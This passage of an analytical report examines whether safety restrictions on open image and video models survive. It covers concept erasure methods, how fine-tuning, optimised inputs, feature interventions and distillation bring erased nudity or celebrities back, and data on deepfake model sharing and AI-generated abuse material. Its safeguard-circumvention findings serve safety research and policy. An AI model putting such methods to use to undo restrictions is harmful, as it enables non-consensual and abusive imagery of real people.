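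| Success rate | Average attempts until the first success | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 14 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 0.02 | 50 | 149 | 25 minutes |

The average is 1/*r*, and the third column gives the smallest *n* for which the formula reaches 0.95. A restriction that removes nine out of ten purple bicycles delays a patient user by less than half an hour. By the same formula, the 12 attempts in the filtering experiment correspond to a success rate between 22 and 24 percent.

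The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Friedrich and colleagues found that some prompts never succeed, so the assumption fails for someone who keeps repeating a single prompt. Creţu and colleagues drew their prompts at random from a large set, so their figures apply to a user who varies the wording.

### What a durable restriction would have to cost

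Creţu and colleagues turn this into a standard for security. A restriction is good enough against a given strategy if:

*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* ≥ *t*ₘₐₓ

Here *t*₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, *t*₂ is the time needed to generate and check one picture, and *Q* is the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of success. The developer chooses *t*ₘₐₓ, the time the restriction should withstand, and the researchers suggest a long period such as 20 years.

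Users of a closed model usually can't train it further, so *t*₁ is zero and the developer has to make *Q* very large. Users of an open model can train it first, and the researchers say adapting it should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

The purple bicycle example shows why a large *Q* isn't enough for an open model. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a user needs almost 30,000 attempts, or about 83 hours. If an hour of further training raises the rate to 0.2, the total time, including training, drops to an hour and two minutes. The user can choose the faster route, so the developer gains very little from making the prompts harder once further training is quick.

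Better detection of children would not solve this. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon character, the Pokémon Sprigatito, that first appeared after the model's training. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after further training on a small set of pictures, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. A cartoon cat is close to things the model could already draw, but so is a child if the model can draw adults.

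They conclude that filtering out children offers limited protection for closed models and none for open ones. "None" is fair by their standard, since further training takes a tiny fraction of the resources used in the original training. But it is harsh given what they measured, because somebody still had to do the further training, and the children still looked about three years older afterwards. Their standard suits offenders who already break the law and share their methods. Casper and colleagues set a lower bar, asking only that harmful fine-tuning be sufficiently burdensome.

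Two other limits narrow the conclusion. The study didn't test filtering out sexual content, which developers do more often than filtering out children. The stand-in produced mostly faces and clothed people, so its results are weak evidence about bodies. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may handle actual abuse images differently.

A developer could also try to raise *t*₁ directly. A method called IMMA changes the weights before release so that later fine-tuning works less well. IMMA would have to resist many kinds of fine-tuning without interfering with the ordinary fine-tuning that users of open models want.

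### Losing the knowledge or losing the route

Lu and colleagues distinguish erasure methods that seem to remove information about a concept from the model from those that mainly stop prompts from eliciting it. With the second kind, the model may still be able to generate the concept by another route.

They applied seven methods to ten kinds of object and three painters' styles, and used classifiers to check for the erased concept under different conditions. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifiers found it. The last column instead gives the percentage of pictures of other concepts that were correct, so higher is better there.

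| Method | Ordinary prompts | Inputs optimised to recover it | Completing a started picture | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

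Kumari and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the concept being removed, and rejected it. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to do better on the concept, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO looks for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

All seven methods appear to work on ordinary prompts. Models treated with the first four often still produce the concept when given the right input, so much of the knowledge must have survived. The other three methods resist such inputs better but do much more damage to other concepts. A developer who wants the knowledge gone must therefore accept lower general quality, at least with these methods.

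In the third test, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. The partly denoised image contains some information about the concept, so a success doesn't prove that the erased model supplied all of it. But every erased model started from the same kind of image, and the one erased by gradient ascent almost never completed the concept. STEREO had seemed to remove the concept almost completely in the other tests, but its completion rate rose from 3.2 to 21.2 percent when the original model ran 10 steps instead of 5.

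Lu and colleagues also looked at what each model generated in place of the erased concept. Models edited with gradient ascent or the task vector method tended to produce one nearby concept, while the two ESD versions produced varied images. This fits the idea that ESD makes the model ignore the word. The researchers caution that some methods don't fit clearly into either group.

### Putting the missing signals back

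In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internal signals with sparse autoencoders. These small networks break the signals down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

For each concept, the researchers compared the original model's responses to pairs of prompts that differed only in that concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. They picked a few dozen features whose response had weakened after erasure. During generation, they added the original response on those features to the erased model's signals, without changing its weights or the prompt. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

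The tests covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods. Bicycles returned in 81 to 100 percent of the pictures. Nudity returned in 48 to 77 percent, compared with at most 6 percent when the random features were used. Most painting styles and copyrighted characters returned much less often. Monet's style never returned, but Seurat's returned in more than half of the pictures with every method tested.

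These rates are probably overestimates. For each combination of concept and method, Shi and colleagues report the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene, and they call the table exploratory. Some pictures also passed the classifier with only a texture or part of the object. Low rates don't prove that a concept was removed, because a different intervention might have worked.

A deeper problem is that the added signals come from the original model, so they may either restore access to knowledge the erased model still has or supply the missing knowledge. The random control can't distinguish between these explanations, because random features carry no information about bicycles. A better test would apply the same signals to a model never trained on images of bicycles. The method is useful for inspection but poses little practical threat, because anyone who has the original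 model has no reason to repair the erased one.

### Erased concepts that come back by accident

A company that downloads a model with erased concepts and fine-tunes it on its own pictures may not intend to undo the erasure. To simulate this, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts with seven methods and then fine-tuned the models on harmless pictures that did not show those concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities.

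The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased content before and after fine-tuning, for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE calculates some new weights directly and also uses further training, while EraseDiff relies on training. The unsafe content was violence, hate, harassment and self-harm.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
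| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Harmless fine-tuning undid most of the erasure done by ESD and EraseDiff. A safety checker can be removed, but fine-tuning the generator would not have changed it, because the checker is a separate program.

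UCE hardly relapsed at all, although it had the highest recovery rate when Lu and colleagues optimised inputs against it. Training on other people's faces does little to change the substitute that UCE assigned to a name, but the knowledge remains in the model, and optimised inputs can recover it. UCE might therefore suit a company worried about accidental relapse, but not one worried about determined users.

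UCE's stability also matters less for unsafe content, because the method had removed little of it. Before any fine-tuning, 64.9 percent of the test pictures were still unsafe. A name is easy to redirect, but violence can be described in many words and often appears in pictures whose prompts contain none of them.

Erased concepts sometimes appeared when the prompt asked for something else, which is the kind of accident that worries website owners. For example, a model with cars erased drew a car after fine-tuning when asked for an aeroplane. UCE also had this problem in at least one test.

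To explain why the erased concept returns, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler model in which all the calculations are linear. They prove that in this model, further training brings back some of the concept if it pushes the weights even partly along the erased direction. For example, suppose the erased concept corresponds to the direction (1, 0) in the weights, and the new pictures push the weights in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Then 0.6 of every unit of change goes along the erased direction. The erasure survives intact only if the new pictures push the weights exactly in the direction (0, 1) or its opposite. Real networks aren't linear, so the result suggests a plausible mechanism for Stable Diffusion but doesn't prove it.

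The choice of fine-tuning pictures seems to matter. Other celebrities are similar to the erased ones, so fine-tuning on landscapes might do less damage to the restriction. But very short training was sometimes enough to bring erased celebrities back. A second study, *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), also deals with suppressed concepts that re-emerge when nobody means to bypass the restriction.

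Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer or the company that fine-tuned the model is responsible for the result. The EU ban puts duties on whoever places a system on the market, so a company would be wise to test its model after fine-tuning, even if the original model passed every test.

### Faster copies

Developers also change models to make them faster. In few-step distillation, they train a copy (the student) to produce in one to four steps what the original (the teacher) produces in several dozen. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, compared two teacher-student pairs, with and without erasure, on 1,000 prompts for nudity. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for newer models. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which NudeNet detected explicit nudity.

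| Erasure | SD 3.5 Large | Its fast student | FLUX Dev | Its fast student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 |

The distilled student models produced more nudity than their teachers in every comparison, and nudity was harder to erase from them. Ziv and Sharif also tried erasing nudity from FLUX Dev before distilling the model. The student was less safe than its teacher, so a developer can't assume that a restriction carries over to the faster version.

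This is partly because ESD and related methods rely on the direction from the model's prediction for an empty prompt to its prediction for the concept, and distillation changes that direction. The cosine similarity between the directions in SD 3.5 Large and its student was only 0.30. The more heavily distilled students were also more sensitive to small changes in their weights, so the effects of an edit were less predictable.

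The researchers designed their own method, DICE, to address these problems, and it lowered the rate for the SD 3.5 student from 32.3 to 3.2 percent. Their attempt to restore nudity by further training largely failed. This is a rare case of an erased image model resisting such training, but the evidence comes from only one retraining technique. The researchers suspect that this technique fails for the same reasons that older erasure methods fail on fast models. If so, the knowledge is still in the model, and a technique made for fast models may recover it.

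### Why filtered language models may resist better

The results for text are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material about biological threats out of a language model's training data and found that the model was substantially resistant to later training on that material. If the same were true of image models, the case for filtering their training data before open release would be much stronger.

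There are at least three reasons to expect a difference. The first is that an image model that was never trained on a certain kind of picture has usually been trained on its parts, so further training only has to teach it to combine them. Scientific expertise also has parts, but a model that has learned the words "virus" and "growth" would still have much more to learn about how to run an experiment.

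An image model also needs less data to learn an unfamiliar object than a language model needs to learn a field of biology. A single picture shows the object's shape, colour and texture, and the model can already render light and perspective. A field of biology consists of many separate facts, few of which follow from the others.

Finally, a user can see at a glance whether a picture is what they wanted and throw away the failures. For someone who wants one picture, a model that succeeds one time in five is therefore almost as good as one that always succeeds. An unreliable model is much less useful for laboratory instructions, because a wrong step may look as convincing as a right one to someone who can't check it.

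These reasons are plausible, but the studies don't test them. The studies also differ in the type of model, how thorough the filter was, how much further training they used and how they define success. It might be hard to teach an image model a missing subject that is visually complicated and unlike anything else in its data, such as an unfamiliar writing system. A language model could probably relearn a single missing fact quickly.

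### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could train two image models that are identical except that one has pictures of a harmless subject filtered out of its training data. They could then erase that subject from a copy of the unfiltered model. They would train the filtered and erased models further on increasing numbers of pictures of the subject, and record when each generates it as well as the unfiltered model does. The amount of further training each model needs, divided by the amount needed to train from scratch, would show how far its restriction falls short of the standard that Creţu and colleagues propose.

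The same experiment would show whether erasure removes knowledge. If the erased model relearns the subject from 20 pictures and the filtered one needs 500, most of the information about the subject must have remained in the erased model's weights. If both need about 500, the erasure probably removed it. To test the explanation about composition, the researchers could repeat the experiment once with a subject that resembles nothing else in the data and once with a combination of familiar parts. They should also include a round of fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, since most users of an open model will do this.

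## Whether a restriction that can be removed still reduces harm

Someone with enough time and suitable pictures can undo nearly every restriction on an open image model. People who accept this still disagree about whether developers should add restrictions. Some think a modest obstacle deters most of the people who might misuse a model. Others think it deters hardly anyone, because once one person removes the restriction, everyone else can download the modified model.

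### The argument from effort

A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge compared laws on AI to the lock on a front door, which keeps out nosy neighbours but not someone willing to break a window. The comparison also applies to technical restrictions. Many people who could misuse a model have only a passing interest in doing so, and some of them will give up if removing the restriction takes an afternoon.

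*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that restrictions matter most for fake nudes because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that teenagers made up more than 80 percent of those arrested in South Korea over a wave of fake sexual images in 2024. The arrest figure probably overstates how many offenders are teenagers, since teenagers may be worse at hiding what they do.

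Kamachee and colleagues also expect restrictions to reduce accidents and keep abusive uses from becoming normal. If a model has a safeguard, a law can also single out people who deliberately remove it.

Their evidence about behaviour comes from online piracy. They cite a 2023 study by Smith, who concluded that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although determined users could still find the pirated copies. The parallel has two weaknesses. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate, so it is harder to predict what a frustrated user will do. Removing the links also made existing copies harder to find but did not make films harder to copy, so the study is better evidence for acting against the sharing of modified models than for restricting the original model.

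### The argument from shared copies

Suppose it takes a skilled person 40 hours to remove a restriction, and 10 minutes to find and install a copy from which someone else has removed it. (These numbers are invented.) Write *M* for the work of modification, *d* for the time needed to get a copy, and *N* for the number of people who use it:

average effort per user = *M* / *N* + *d*

The table compares this restriction with one that takes twice as long to undo.

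| People using the copy | 40 hours to undo | 80 hours to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours 10 minutes | 80 hours 10 minutes |
| 100 | 34 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10 minutes 14 seconds | 10 minutes 29 seconds |

If everyone removes the restriction on their own, the stronger restriction doubles the effort each person needs. If 10,000 people share one copy of the model with the restriction removed, the extra work averages about 14 seconds per person. A developer could add more effort per person by making that copy harder to find.

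The average is misleading because one person does all the work, so the outcome depends on whether anyone is willing to do it. Suppose 5,000 people have the skill, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making and sharing an unrestricted copy. By the formula for repeated attempts in the previous section, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.3 percent. If a restriction halves each person's chance, the overall chance is still 92 percent. If it cuts each person's chance to a tenth, the overall chance falls to 39 percent. Stronger restrictions can therefore help even when people share copies, but they have to deter nearly everyone with the skill.

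People who use undressing websites don't need to spend even ten minutes removing a restriction. Kamachee and colleagues describe how modified open models end up in these services, which visitors can use without installing anything. They cite a count by the research company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of fake intimate images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, an average of about 700,000 each. These services are a serious problem for the argument from effort, because the unskilled teenagers it relies on can use a service whose operator has already removed the restriction.

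Sharing modified models saves less work when the target is a private person. Thousands of people can use a model modified to draw nudity again, but few besides the person who made it want a model that imitates a particular classmate. Anyone targeting a private person once had to train such a model, but the Internet Watch Foundation now reports that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness from a single picture without further training.

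### Which Stable Diffusion versions people kept

The history of Stable Diffusion seems to offer a direct test, because Stability AI filtered the training data far more strictly for version 2.0 than for version 1. Kamachee and colleagues counted each version's variants on Civitai, which are models or add-ons made by fine-tuning a published model. The table gives the number of variants that the site classed as NSFW and the ratio of these to the other variants, both as published by the researchers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the approximate number of other variants.

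| Version | NSFW variants | Ratio of NSFW to other | Other variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| 2.x (2022) | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL (2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer NSFW variants than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer other variants. Most of the drop therefore reflects how few people wanted to build on version 2 for any purpose. The ratio of NSFW variants to other variants, which allows for this, fell from 0.49 to 0.20, a reduction of about 60 percent.

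Even that ratio may not isolate the filter's effect. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder that recognized fewer artists and celebrities, and in the Reddit posts that Kamachee and colleagues quote, users complained about these losses together with those from the filter. People who wanted sexual pictures of celebrities had two reasons to avoid version 2.0. The filter also made the model worse at drawing people, which may have contributed to its general unpopularity. If so, the ratio understates the filter's effect.

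Version 2.1 had a much looser filter, so interest should have recovered if the strict filter had been the main obstacle, yet the count of 186 covers both versions. The extra training may have been too short to restore much. Users may also have already settled on version 1, which had a growing stock of variants that generally didn't work with version 2.

Kamachee and colleagues write that Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on NSFW images with SDXL, but SDXL's technical report gives no details. Their main evidence is that people used the model for sexual content, so the SDXL figures can't also serve as independent proof that unfiltered data leads to such use.

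Download counts also show that people kept using the older version. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, months after Runway removed its own copy from the site. The two most popular Stable Diffusion models there were 1.5 and SDXL, which together had 5 million downloads a month. These counts can include automated and repeated downloads, so they don't measure the number of users.

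Most people who wanted sexual images used a different version instead of modifying version 2. They took the easier route, which supports part of the argument from effort. But the filter may have changed which model they used without changing how many images they made. Version 2 might have reduced harm more if version 1 had not already been public.

### Variants that imitate real people

To measure how widely people share modified models, Hawkins and colleagues collected every variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 variants, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. They treated these as deepfake variants because nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. In a closer study of 2,083 such variants on two sites, 96 percent imitated women.

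That is an average of 433 downloads per variant. If making a variant took an hour (another invented figure), that would be about 8 seconds of work per download. The 100 most popular variants accounted for about a tenth of all downloads, so demand extended far beyond a few film stars. Some of the people depicted were hardly public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The argument from shared copies holds even if only one person does the work, but in this case 2,804 people had uploaded at least one variant. About half of them had uploaded just one, while one person had uploaded 975. Many hobbyists could evidently make a variant, and those who shared them earned little, with tips on all the variants totaling about $1,500.

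These figures show that sharing is common, but they don't measure how much abuse followed. One person may download hundreds of variants, and may use each one to make many pictures or none. Many of the pictures may not have been sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of the variants "sexy" and only 0.1 percent "nsfw", but the site prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. In the closer study, the researchers saw no sign that anyone depicted had consented. They couldn't count privately shared variants.

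The study also can't show whether restrictions on the original models made a difference. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released its first FLUX model. By December, 44 percent of the new FLUX variants in the researchers' Civitai sample imitated real people. Hawkins and colleagues think FLUX became popular for this because it produced better pictures and was cheaper to customise, but they didn't examine its safeguards. Better pictures and lower costs can evidently attract misuse as well as ordinary use, so a comparison of models that ignores quality will overstate or understate the effect of their restrictions.

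After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, volunteers saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months, Kamachee and colleagues report. That is about one in seven of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The true share that survived is unknown, because the two counts have different dates and definitions and other copies surely survived elsewhere. Still, the ban probably made many variants harder to find, and the example with 10,000 users suggests that adding this kind of difficulty is worthwhile.

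### Video models

Kamachee and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in video. In late 2025 they counted search results for ten popular families of open video models on Reddit and Civitai, including an archive of models removed from Civitai. They divided each family's share of the NSFW results by its share of the other results. Alibaba's Wan 2 models, for example, had 40.1 percent of the NSFW results on Reddit and 15.8 percent of the rest, a ratio of 2.5. A ratio above 1 means a family appears more often in sexual contexts than its general popularity would predict.

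The researchers also checked what each developer had said about safeguards. The table combines the two sets of results for five of the ten families.

| Model family | What the developer reported | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio on Civitai and archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2 | One sentence on filtering the data | 2.54 | 1.50 |
| CogVideoX | Unspecified filtering and tests, by email | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Cosmos | Tests for sexual content and CSAM | 0.01 | 0.83 |
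| LTX-Video | Nothing | 0.04 | 2.33 |
| Mochi 1 | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the table, models whose developers reported safeguards don't consistently have lower ratios than models whose developers reported none. Wan 2 has high ratios despite its filtering, and Mochi 1 has very low ones although its developer reported no safeguards. Mochi 1 may have had unreported safeguards, or Wan's filter may have been weak, but differences in quality or ease of use could explain the results just as well. The ranking also depends on the platform, since LTX-Video is rare in sexual contexts on one and overrepresented on the other.

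The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They wrote to all ten developers but received only one short reply, and say they couldn't directly analyse how safeguards relate to harm. They also assume that a model's use for sexual content in general reasonably indicates its use for images of people who didn't consent. Much sexual content is lawful and shows invented adults, while few of the celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted carried an explicit label.

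The comparison with Grok shows how quickly such a ranking can go out of date. In November 2025, Grok's video generator had a ratio of 0.58 on Reddit, well below the ratios of the most misused open models, although its owner had deliberately allowed sexual content. A few weeks later, people were using Grok's image editing to make up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

### What offenders do, and what the reports count

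The Internet Watch Foundation searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and has legal permission to view it, so its analysts can observe people who have already decided to break the law. The foundation calls open models the tool of choice for offenders who generate CSAM. On some forums, offenders warn one another against hosted services, or ban people who try to use them, because they fear the companies running these services could identify users. The risk of arrest seems to deter this group more than the effort of getting around restrictions.

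These forums closely fit the argument from shared copies. In December 2025 analysts found 202 models on one of them, including models of known abuse victims. In an earlier case, one offender shared models of 128 victims. Another, who makes both models and images, received more than 3,000 messages of thanks on one forum. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes methods that can take months to master, so most offenders presumably depend on a few skilled people. If so, the authorities might achieve more by arresting those few than developers could by making restrictions take them some hours longer to remove.

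The foundation also counts the material it finds. The table combines its annual figures with a half-year figure reported in The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | No figure |

The first two image figures come from subtracting the videos from the totals, and the one for 2024 assumes that the foundation counted both years the same way. The rise in videos coincided with the release of several open video models in 2025, which the foundation thinks may have contributed. The timing makes this explanation plausible, but video generators of every kind improved that year.

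*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation counted more of these images in the first half of 2026. This increase followed an apparent fall of about a third in 2025, when image models were certainly not getting worse. The foundation's analysts believe offenders switched to video, but the analysts may instead have looked in different places. The foundation says its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. Analysts also record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata shows that it is, so the most convincing fakes may be missing from the count.

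None of these figures can be broken down by type of model, because an investigator who finds an abuse image usually can't tell whether the model behind it had a filter, an erased concept or a safety checker that someone switched off. The counts show that abuse continues despite existing restrictions, but not how much there would have been without them.

Reports from victims come closer to measuring casual misuse. A British service that helps children get intimate images of themselves removed received 420 reports of apparently faked or manipulated pictures in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The number of reports depends on whether children know about the service, but not on where analysts search. The reports don't identify the model used either.

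### Comparisons that would isolate the restriction

Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 are probably the best existing pair for testing whether the filter had an effect of its own. They share a design and a text encoder, came out two weeks apart, and differ mainly in how strict the filter was and how much training they received. Kamachee and colleagues counted them together, but if Civitai's records separate them, someone could compare the ratio of NSFW to other variants for each. A clearly higher ratio for 2.1, which had the looser filter, would suggest that the filter had an effect. The result would be rough, because the two models have only 186 NSFW variants between them.

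Releasing two models on the same day that differ only in their safeguards would give a cleaner comparison, but it would still measure users' preferences rather than harm, because anyone who wanted the restricted content would choose the unrestricted model. It would also put a less safe model into circulation for the sake of research.

Researchers could avoid both problems by testing a harmless subject such as dragons. They would train two models identically, except that one model's training data would contain no pictures of dragons. Each model would go to a separate group of volunteers, who could share modified versions within their group and would agree to let the researchers record what they generate. If few people in the restricted group ever made dragons, that would support the argument from effort. If one volunteer soon restored the model's ability to make dragons and the others downloaded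 that version, that would support the argument from shared copies. Repeating the experiment with a restriction that takes longer to remove would show whether the additional hours delayed the first shared copy.

The effect of a default setting is easier to test. A company could release image software with the safety checker on for a random half of its adult users and off for the rest, and give both groups a visible switch to change it. After a month, it could compare how many people in each group had changed the setting and how many lawful nudes each group had generated.

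Both experiments would leave out the people who cause the most concern. Someone who wants pictures of dragons may give up sooner than someone who wants to humiliate a classmate, and an offender won't join a study that records every picture.
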